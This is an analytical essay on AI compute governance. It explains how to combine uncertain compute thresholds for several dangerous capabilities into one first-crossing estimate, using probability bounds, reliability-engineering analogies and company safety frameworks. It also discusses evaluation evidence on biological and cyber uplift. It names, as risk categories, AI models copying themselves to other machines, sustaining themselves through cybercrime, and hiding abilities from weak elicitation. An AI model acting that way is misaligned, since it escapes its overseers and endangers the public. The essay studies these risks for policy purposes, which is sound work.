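# The earliest dangerous AI capability: combining separate compute thresholds into one first-crossing estimate

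## What a training-compute ceiling must stay below

A training-compute ceiling is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an AI model, meant to keep anyone from building a model that could help cause a catastrophe. Such a model might break into computer networks, copy itself to other machines and keep itself running there, take over the research that produces better models, or help a novice make a biological weapon. These abilities may appear at different amounts of compute, so a single ceiling that has to prevent all of them must be below the amount at which the first one appears.

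The EU's AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order set compute thresholds that trigger duties such as reporting and testing, which is less restrictive than a ceiling. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using compute as an initial filter but warns against going much further, because compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the harm it may cause. If a filter is set too low, some harmless models are evaluated unnecessarily, whereas a ceiling set too low blocks every useful model above it. A ceiling set too high lets a developer legally build a dangerous model.

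### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nearly all of them today are floating-point operations, or FLOP. The figure is a total and not a speed: *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance that a car has travelled. For a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a simple rule gives a good approximation:

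training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it is trained on. The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so this run would occupy about 33,000 such chips for a week, and longer in practice, since chips rarely reach full speed.

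Amounts like these are easier to compare by their exponents. On the log10 scale 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP becomes 24.8, and each whole step is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which comes to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. (Epoch AI is a research institute that keeps public databases on AI models.)

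On this scale, the choice of which training stages to count makes little difference. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, called pre-training, while the EU's AI Act also counts later stages such as fine-tuning. In 2024, the highest ratio of fine-tuning to pre-training compute that Heim and Koessler knew of, excluding one small robotics model, was about 14%, which would add 0.06 orders of magnitude to the total. A developer who used as much compute on the later stages as on pre-training would add 0.3.

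### Why the limit falls on compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement that would cap training compute at 10^24 FLOP. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI concedes that limits on capability itself would be ideal, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. They can estimate its compute before they start, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips.

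Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that discovering a model's danger after training would be too late. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which anyone can copy, so a government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to its rivals that every copy was gone.

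The drawback of acting early is that training compute tracks ability only roughly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and gives it a score of 147. It estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, and gives it a score of 150. The margins of error on the scores overlap, and Epoch marks both compute figures as speculative. If those figures are right, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute.

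### Capability thresholds and onset compute

A capability threshold is a stated level of one dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Its onset compute is the least training compute at which some model reaches that level, using the methods and data available on a stated date. Onset compute therefore depends on the best training recipe in the world, not on what a typical developer achieves with the same budget.

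*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a harmless example of a sudden jump in ability: early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that ability actually grows smoothly and only seems to jump because answers are marked as either right or wrong. Even a smoothly growing ability crosses a fixed threshold at some amount of compute, so the dispute matters more for whether the onset compute can be predicted than for whether it exists. If growth is smooth, testers could see the crossing approach in smaller models, which they could not do if the jump is real.

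According to MIRI, nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to reach any of the relevant dangerous capabilities. Developers plan large training runs using scaling laws, which predict a model's error in guessing text. Relating that error to a real-world ability requires a separate step. The scaling laws also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both have changed.

### Why an onset compute carries a date

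Better algorithms and better training data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. An onset compute of 10^26 FLOP therefore applies only to a particular date. Estimates of how fast onset compute falls differ widely.

The older estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates its finding that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study.

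Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central figure of about six. They first placed models on a common scale of capability, C, and then assumed that C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each generation share a recipe but differ in scale. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k, which varies between generations. The first two LLaMA generations imply gains of five and four times a year, LLaMA 3.1 implies twenty, and the full range runs from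 1 (no gain) to 50.

In a less prominent result from the same paper, Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date, whatever their size, and found a gain of about nine times a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This faster figure is arguably the one to use, because onset compute by definition depends on the best recipe available.

Later estimates are higher still. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay, Ho gave his personal best guess as about ten times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. His estimate includes gains from better data and the later stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each of several capability levels with the least training compute, then averages the slopes using weights its author chose by judgement. Ho warns that fits of this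 kind often rest on a handful of models and sometimes produce absurd rates.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Time for onset compute to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of 231 language models | 2.7× | 0.43 | 28 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 0.78 | 15 months |
| Ho's own guess, Epoch AI | 10× | 1.0 | 12 months |
| MIRI, cheapest model at each level | about 60× | 1.76 | 7 months |

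All four rates come from years when developers could build ever larger models, which a ceiling would prevent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares today's dominant design, the Transformer, with the older LSTM and finds that the Transformer's advantage depends heavily on scale. At around 10^15 FLOP, the measured innovations together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about eight, compared with the 22,000-fold gain over a decade that the older work implies for large models. If most progress has come from methods that help only in large runs, onset compute would fall more slowly once runs stopped growing. However, the experiments stop at about 10^18 FLOP, and Ho points out that the figures for large models are extrapolated a further five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a possible counter to this slowdown, because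 researchers under a lasting compute limit might turn to methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past rates are a fair starting point for a world with a ceiling, but they could be too high or too low.

### How a model becomes evidence

A model with known compute and well-tested abilities is evidence of where a threshold lies. The last model judged below the threshold and the first judged above it bracket the onset compute. Because training methods become more efficient, the earlier model's compute has to be adjusted to the later model's date. Suppose that a model from January 2025 used 10^25 FLOP and fell short, and that a model from January 2026 used 10^26 FLOP and passed. If efficiency improved sixfold over that year, a developer could have matched the failed model in January 2026 with only 10^24.2 FLOP. The bracket for January 2026 would then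 run from 24.2 to 26 on the log10 scale, rather than from 25 to 26.

A model that passes a capability test sets a firm upper bound on the compute required, because its own training compute was enough. A failure gives a weaker lower bound, because another training recipe might have succeeded with the same compute, or the testers might have missed the ability. MIRI lists poor elicitation, the failure to draw out all that a model can do, among the standing weaknesses of these tests. Improvements after the main training run make the lower bound even less certain. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute (0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude). Companies also sometimes report that they cannot rule a capability out, which establishes neither bound.

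The larger obstacle is that the training compute of the models most likely to cross a threshold first is not public. Epoch AI's August 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has figures for models whose developers publish the weights, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* inferred a parameter count for Anthropic's Claude Mythos from the memory of the chips it probably runs on, but calculating compute also requires the number of training tokens. Compute could instead be extrapolated from the fivefold yearly growth, but the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5 suggests that such an estimate could be off by most of an order of magnitude.

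### Writing the uncertainty down

Nobody knows the exact compute threshold at which a dangerous capability appears, so it is best described by a probability distribution over log10 FLOP. The cumulative form of this distribution, F(c), is more useful for setting a limit. It gives the probability that the threshold is at or below 10^c FLOP, so it starts near 0 at small amounts of compute and never falls as c increases. If F(25) is 0.3, there is a 30% chance that 10^25 FLOP is enough for the capability to appear, and the chance that the threshold lies between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is F(26) − F(25).

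Turning the bracket from 24.2 to 26 into such a curve requires one more assumption, about how the probability is distributed between the ends. If it is spread evenly, F(25) = 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%. Someone who distrusts the failed test might put a tenth of the probability below 24.2 and spread the rest evenly, which raises F(25) to 50%. For a capability that no model has yet shown, the bracket has no upper end, and the curve may level off below 1 because more compute with present methods might never produce the capability.

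The whole curve shifts towards less compute each year, and it also flattens because the speed of the shift is uncertain. Suppose a threshold were known to be exactly 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency improved at a constant rate within Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year, the threshold in two years would be anywhere from 10^22.6 to 10^25.4 FLOP. Barnett concludes that a ceiling must come down as efficiency improves, and MIRI's draft agreement would also restrict the research that improves efficiency. Biological uplift, cyber offence, autonomous replication and automated AI research each have their own curve, and a ceiling at c fails if the onset compute for any of the four is at or below c.

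## How the earliest of several uncertain thresholds is calculated

To find the chance that a ceiling fails, the separate curves have to be combined into one. Let C1, C2, ..., Cn be the onset computes of n dangerous capabilities, all for the same date and all on the log10 scale. The first-crossing compute is the smallest of them:

M = min(C1, C2, ..., Cn)

M is as uncertain as the onset computes that determine it, so it also has a probability distribution. The simplest way to find that distribution is to start from the opposite event. M is above c only when every onset compute is above c, which gives

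P(M ≤ c) = 1 − P(C1 > c and C2 > c and ... and Cn > c)

The formula also works for a capability that might never appear, no matter how much compute is used. In the cases where it never appears, its onset compute is infinite, so it doesn't affect the minimum.

The separate curves F1(c), ..., Fn(c), known as marginal distributions, are not enough to calculate the joint probability on the right, which is the chance that all the onset computes are above c. That probability also depends on how the onset computes are related. However, some conclusions hold whatever that relationship is.

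### Why the lowest median is too high

A compute ceiling set at the lowest median estimate for any capability, as if danger began there, fails with a probability of at least 50%, and usually more. The capability with that median already has a 50% chance of having appeared at that level of compute. The other capabilities can add to that chance but cannot reduce it.

The size of the increase depends on how close together the curves are. In an invented example, four capabilities have independent onset computes that follow the same normal curve on a log scale, with a median of 10^26 FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The chance that all four onsets are above 10^26 FLOP is 0.5^4, or 6%, so a ceiling set there fails with a probability of 94%. The median of M is where (1 − F(c))^4 = 0.5, which gives F(c) = 15.9%. That is one standard deviation below the curve's median, or 10^25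 FLOP. The shortcut would therefore set the ceiling ten times too high even for someone willing to accept a 50% risk.

If the four medians are instead 25, 26, 27 and 28, with the same spread, the first capability mostly determines M. A ceiling at 25 then has a 59% chance of failing. The median of M is about 24.8, so the shortcut is still wrong, but only by 0.2 orders of magnitude.

The shortcut also leaves out some capabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that training with present methods can ever produce a model that can replicate autonomously. The capability's cumulative probability never reaches 50%, so it has no median to compare with the others. Yet most of that 40% probability could lie at small amounts of compute, where it would matter most for a compute ceiling.

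### Limits that hold under any dependence

The marginal distributions alone are enough to put the probability of a first crossing between two limits:

largest of the Fi(c) ≤ P(M ≤ c) ≤ the smaller of 1 and F1(c) + F2(c) + ... + Fn(c)

The lower limit follows from the argument about medians. If one capability has a 10% chance of appearing by c, the chance that at least one capability appears by c is at least 10%. The upper limit is the sum of the separate probabilities, capped at 1 because no probability can exceed 1. The sum is never too low, because it counts every case in which at least one capability appears, but it can be too high, because it counts a case twice if two capabilities appear in it and three times if three do.

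These are the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. As Salako (2025) explains in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, they are the tightest limits possible when only the separate probabilities are known, because each limit is reached exactly under some form of dependence.

Salako draws each event as a strip along a line of length 1, with the strip's length equal to the event's probability. The chance that at least one event happens is the length of line the strips cover. If all the strips start at the same end, the longest one covers the others, and the covered length is the largest probability. If the strips lie end to end, the covered length is the sum of the probabilities.

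Strips that start at the same end represent perfect positive dependence between the onset computes. A single unknown quantity then determines all of them, so if one is at the 20th percentile of its own curve, the others are at the 20th percentile of theirs, though those percentiles can be at very different amounts of compute. If any capability has appeared by c, the one with the largest Fi(c) has appeared too, so the others add nothing to the risk.

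Strips laid end to end represent capabilities that never appear together by c. Learning that a model below the ceiling can conduct cyberattacks would then prove that no such model can help with biological weapons. This seems unlikely, since the same improvements in training tend to help with both. The risk cannot exceed the upper limit, but it is probably lower.

The upper limit also stops being informative at fairly low probabilities. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a paper on chains of AI agents, shows that the guaranteed chance of every part succeeding drops to zero once the average reliability of the m parts falls to 1 − 1/m. Similarly, the upper limit for n thresholds reaches 100% once their separate probabilities average 1/n. With four capabilities at 25% each, the upper limit is 100% while the lower limit is only 25%.

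Calculating both limits at every value of c gives two curves, and the true distribution of M lies between them. For the four identical curves with a median of 26, the median of M could be from 24.85 to 26.

### The independent case

The chance that all the onset computes are above c can be built up one capability at a time. It is the chance that C1 is above c, multiplied by the chance that C2 is above c given that C1 is, and so on down the list. If the onset computes are independent, knowing about the earlier ones does not change the chances for the later ones. Each factor is then simply 1 − Fi(c), and

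P(M ≤ c) = 1 − (1 − F1(c)) × (1 − F2(c)) × ... × (1 − Fn(c))

When the separate probabilities are small, this figure is close to their sum. Two independent capabilities at 5% each appear together in only 0.25% of cases, so adding their probabilities double-counts very little. At the low probabilities that matter for a cautious ceiling, assuming independence therefore gives almost the highest risk that the marginal distributions allow, rather than a value midway between the two limits.

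If learning that some onset computes are above c makes it more likely that the rest are too, each factor in the chain is at least 1 − Fi(c), and the true risk is at or below the figure calculated by assuming independence. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same point about a chain of agents that fails when any agent fails. They note that multiplying the separate reliabilities overstates the risk of failure if the agents tend to fail together. Assuming independence is therefore cautious for a ceiling, as long as the dependence is positive. How much it overstates the risk depends on the strength of the correlation.

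Evidence that each pair of onset computes is independent would be of limited use, because three or more events can be related even when no two of them are. According to *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020), the simple sum is at most 4/3 of the best upper limit for pairwise independent events, so this evidence could lower the guaranteed maximum by at most a quarter.

### Two invented examples

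The probabilities in these examples are invented to show the arithmetic. In example A, each of four capabilities has a 5% chance of appearing at or below a candidate ceiling. In example B, the chances are 10%, 6%, 3% and 1%.

| | Example A: 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | Example B: 10%, 6%, 3%, 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit (perfect positive dependence) | 5% | 10% |
| Independence | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| Upper limit (never together) | 20% | 20% |

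The independent figure for example A is 1 − 0.95^4. For example B it is 1 − 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99.

The probabilities add up to 20% in both examples, so the upper limit is the same. The lower limit is higher in example B because one capability accounts for half of the total. The gap between the limits is the combined probability of every capability except the most likely one, which is 15 percentage points in A and 10 in B. If one capability had the whole 20%, both limits would be 20% and dependence would make no difference.

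Studying the dependence between thresholds is most useful when several are about equally likely to be crossed below a given compute ceiling. The same marginal distributions can then allow a 5% or a 20% risk that at least one is crossed, depending on how the thresholds are related. If one threshold is much more likely to be crossed than the others, improving the estimate of its curve is more useful than studying how it relates to the rest.

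### The analogy with a series system

Reliability engineers have used the same arithmetic for decades to analyze series systems, which fail as soon as any part fails. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (Papaioannou and Straub, 2024) represents the failure of a series system as the union of the failures of its parts. The general ceiling behaves like a series system in which each capability threshold is a part and compute takes the place of time in service.

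A US military handbook published by NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command for ships, traces the product rule to the team that built Germany's V-1 missile in the Second World War. If each of n identical elements survives with probability 1/x, all n survive with probability (1/x)^n, a rule engineers sometimes call Lusser's law. A machine made of many fairly reliable parts can therefore be quite unreliable, and so can a compute ceiling that has to prevent many fairly unlikely crossings. Actuaries study the same kind of minimum when they calculate the time until the first death in a couple. *The minimum failure time*, a chapter of an actuarial textbook, extends the theory to failure times that are not independent.

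The analogy is weaker in its assumptions about the parts. The handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the series model requires that the parts fail independently, at least until the first failure, that the first failure brings down the system, and that each part has a known life distribution.

A known life distribution is the hardest condition to meet. An engineer can run a thousand pumps until they break and count how many fail in the first year. Fi(c) instead describes how uncertain people are about a single number, and a ceiling is meant to prevent the training run that would reveal it.

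Two onset computes can therefore be dependent only because people are unsure about something that affects both, such as how efficient the best training recipe is. Pumps, by contrast, fail together because something physical links them, such as a shared power supply, and an engineer can measure how often this happens. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured joint failures in language-model agents, using an experiment with 18,000 runs in which pairs of agents worked one after the other. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed in 90% of the runs in which either did, so a calculation that assumed independence would have been badly wrong. Nobody can measure a similar figure for onset computes, because the history of AI can't be rerun.

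A model able to automate AI research could improve training methods and so lower the other thresholds. This would strongly link the capabilities, but only after the threshold for automated research had been crossed, so NIST's phrase "at least until a failure occurs" allows for it. The link does not change where the first crossing is, although it matters a great deal for what happens next.

The most important difference is that an engineer works from a list of physical parts that are distinct whatever anyone calls them, while the analyst chooses which dangerous capabilities to list, where to draw the boundaries between them, and the level at which each counts as dangerous.

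### What the minimum takes for granted

The argument for keeping a general ceiling below M can be set out as follows:

1. The list contains every capability that the ceiling has to prevent.
2. The thresholds are set at comparable levels of danger.
3. Crossing any one of them is unacceptable.
4. Therefore the ceiling has to be below the smallest onset compute on the list.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premise that a single crossing is always unacceptable concerns risk tolerance, which matters when choosing a ceiling. The other two premises affect the calculation of M.

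### Dangers missing from the list

Published lists of dangerous capabilities differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes biological, cyber and AI research abilities, but also chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, deception and unconstrained autonomy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) groups autonomous replication with deception, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), power seeking and agency, and classifies biological and cyber risks separately, as misuse.

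Leaving out a danger can make the estimate of M too high but not too low, because adding an item to a list cannot raise its minimum. The list is probably incomplete. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* predicts that more capable models will have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. The Singapore document adds that developers often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use.

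One remedy is to add a term for "other" dangers, with its own onset compute and curve. If its probability at the ceiling in example A is also 5%, the combined probability is between 5% and 25%, or 22.6% if the thresholds are independent. If the added term's probability is 10%, the range is 10% to 30%, and the independent case is 26.7%.

Nobody can test for a danger that nobody has thought of, so the size of this term is a judgement, but evidence can inform it. If millions of people have used a model for a year without revealing a new kind of catastrophic ability, that is some evidence that the curve is low up to that model's compute. There is no such evidence above the largest training run so far, so the curve should rise faster there.

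A critic could object that an "other" term can justify any ceiling, because its author can make it as large as they like. This is a good reason to publish the result both with and without the term. If a proposed ceiling is acceptable only when the term is zero, its supporters are assuming that the list of capabilities is complete, and they should defend that assumption.

### One capability counted several times

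A longer list does not always give a better estimate, because splitting one ability into several can raise the result without any new evidence. Suppose the analyst in example A replaces cyber offence with five narrower abilities, such as finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and moving through a network unnoticed. Each of the five receives the same 5% as the original. The list now has eight entries, and the independent formula gives 1 − 0.95^8, or 33.7%, instead of 18.5%.

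The error is treating the parts as independent. If the same models acquire all five abilities at about the same compute, the five entries count one capability five times, and the probability that at least one has been acquired is still about 5%. The lower limit stays at 5% however often a capability is repeated, because repetition does not change the largest probability. The upper limit rises from 20% to 40%, which is still valid but less useful.

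Often the narrower abilities are dangerous only together. An attacker may need to find a flaw, exploit it and stay hidden, all in the same operation. The danger then arrives with the last of the three abilities, so its onset compute is the largest of theirs. This is a parallel system inside a series system, an arrangement that Papaioannou and Straub use to describe engineering systems in general. Counting each necessary step as a separate danger makes the estimate of the first crossing too low. Deception and situational awareness may also be dangerous mainly in combination with a model's other abilities, which raises the question of whether to count them separately.

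The practical rule is to list outcomes that would each be a catastrophe on their own and estimate one curve for each. Narrower abilities can still help to estimate a curve, as long as the analyst does not also count them separately. Merging outcomes can also go too far. An analyst who groups every biological danger together but pictures only a well-known virus may set the group's probability too low, because an easier route to a different weapon would also count.

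### Levels that do not match

Choosing a milder level of one capability lowers the minimum by definition. A model that can help an expert design a new pathogen and help a novice make a known one has passed both levels, but if the novice's level is easier, a smaller model may have passed it earlier. If the milder level raises one of the 5% figures in example A to 12%, the lower and upper limits become 12% and 27%, and the figure assuming independence rises from 18.5% to 24.6%, again without any new evidence.

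The thresholds that developers use are hard to compare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes several "critical capability thresholds". A model can cross the one for cyber offence by cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws by at least a factor of ten. To cross the replication threshold, it has to support itself through cybercrime and be able to copy itself without limit. The biology threshold requires only expert-level guidance that makes weapons development more accessible or more severe, with no minimum increase. Under definitions like these, the biology threshold could easily be crossed first because it is the lowest, regardless of how dangerous that capability is compared with the others.

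A common scale would solve the problem. One candidate is to state a limit on risk as a probability together with an amount of harm, such as a number of deaths. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, describes this option for companies in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) derives thresholds for misuse from expected harm, which is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, but with large uncertainties in the numbers. For biology, it lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon. For automated AI research, it uses the increase in the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, so that threshold is not on the same scale as the others.

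Another drawback of expected harm is that, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, it depends partly on how a developer releases a model: the same model does more harm if anyone can download it than if a company monitors each user. A ceiling on training compute applies before anyone has decided how to release the model. Any estimate of the training compute at which expected harm reaches a given level must therefore state an assumption about release, and the cautious assumption is that the weights will become public.

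Until the capabilities are all defined at the same level of severity, an analyst can calculate M separately for a milder level and a more severe one, applying the same level to every capability each time. For example, if four independent capabilities each had a 12% chance of reaching the milder level below the ceiling and a 5% chance of reaching the severe level, the chance that at least one does so would be 40% for the milder level and 18.5% for the severe one.

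## Biological uplift and cyber offence as thresholds

The largest AI companies have defined milder and more severe levels of dangerous capability in biology and cyber offence, and they judge their new flagship models against these levels. Those judgements and a few outside tests make up most of the public evidence about where the two thresholds lie. The evidence below concerns general-purpose language models, because protein and genome models, and small models that find software flaws, raise separate problems.

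OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2.

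| | Milder level | More severe level |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI | High: gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production of a threat without a person |
| Biology, Anthropic | CB-1: concerns weapons that already exist | CB-2: concerns new weapons |
| Cyber offence, OpenAI | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |

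If an entry contains an "or", meeting either condition is enough, so the onset compute for that level is the smaller of the two conditions' onset computes.

### Help for novices with known agents

OpenAI first applied its High level to biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate software. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and it described the decision as a precaution. Earlier that year, Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached an earlier version of the company's lower threshold (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025).

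Both companies apply the lower level to their newer flagship models. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026, and OpenAI placed both of its GPT-6.2 models at High in November.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that gives a different impression. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came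 from.

In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it. The available models included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had been unable to clear.

However, the trial would probably have missed a moderate effect because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

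Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. In the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

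Whether the mid-2025 models had crossed the threshold depends on how much help counts as "meaningful", which OpenAI's definition does not specify. The published interval is close to a normal curve on a log scale, which gives an 85% chance that the models helped at all, about a 41% chance that they raised the success rate by at least half, and about a 13% chance that they at least doubled it.

Some features of the trial make the models look less useful than they could be. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Other features made the work easier than a real attempt would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they split the project into separate tasks that participants never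 had to combine.

### Why advice and results differ

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has reported more worrying results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet.

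These findings are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues. AISI's fivefold figure is for writing a workable plan, while the trial measured whether people could carry one out. Within the trial, AI also helped people more with starting tasks and getting through the early steps than with finishing.

Part of the difficulty may be manual skill, which people learn by watching and practising. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If skill were the only barrier, more training compute might never remove it, and the curve for novices would level off well below 1. But the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND, summarized in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Larger or better-trained models tend to fix that sort of problem.

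Models have continued to struggle with DNA sequences. Participants in the trial got incorrect sequences from the models, and EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that AISI found that models performed better on biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

### Why a declared threshold can stay uncertain

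When a company declares that a model has reached a level, it is deciding how cautious to be as well as stating what it believes. A responsible company will declare a level before it is sure, because missing safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe, while unnecessary ones annoy customers and slow legitimate research. The declaration is therefore a poor measure of onset compute.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a new model has reached the novice level. The company is cautious: it would declare the level in 95% of the cases where the model had reached it, and in 50% of the cases where it had not. After a declaration, the chance that the model has really reached the level is

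0.40 × 0.95 / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 56%

If the company instead waited for a convincing demonstration, and so declared falsely in only 5% of cases, the result would be 93%. A precautionary declaration should raise the curve at that model's compute, but not to 1.

Later declarations do not show when the first crossing happened. Once a company has applied its safeguards to one model, it has little reason to find out whether that model needed them, and it can keep the same label for the next. The true crossing could have come with the first model given that label or with a later one, or it may not have happened yet. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, which is weaker than its best model, still gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

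The trial can suggest a lower end for the novice curve. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, one of the models in the trial, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 25.8 on the log10 scale. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same ability would have needed 0.5 orders of magnitude less compute by April 2026, or 25.3. This lower bound is even weaker than the one a failed test usually gives, because participants had GPT-5 only briefly and the trial could not exclude moderate help.

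The threshold estimate has no upper bound because no published experiment shows novices completing this kind of work much more often with AI than without it. If the declarations of 2025 were correct, the compute used for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent would be an upper bound, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed its model's figure.

### Help for experts with new agents

The more severe biological level covers help for experts, who can already do most of the laboratory work but need ideas or rare knowledge. No developer has declared that a model has reached it, although Anthropic has come close. In *Claude Fable 5* (June 2026), Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross this level (CB-2) but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic found in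 July that Opus 5 did not reach CB-2, and later concluded the same about Mythos 5.1.

ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* compares the wording of CB-2 in two versions of Anthropic's policy. The older version focused on helping moderately resourced teams that include experts. The newer one requires that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes this change as a clarification, but if the new test is harder to pass, its onset compute is higher, even though no model has changed. Anthropic's remark that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers seems closer to the older wording.

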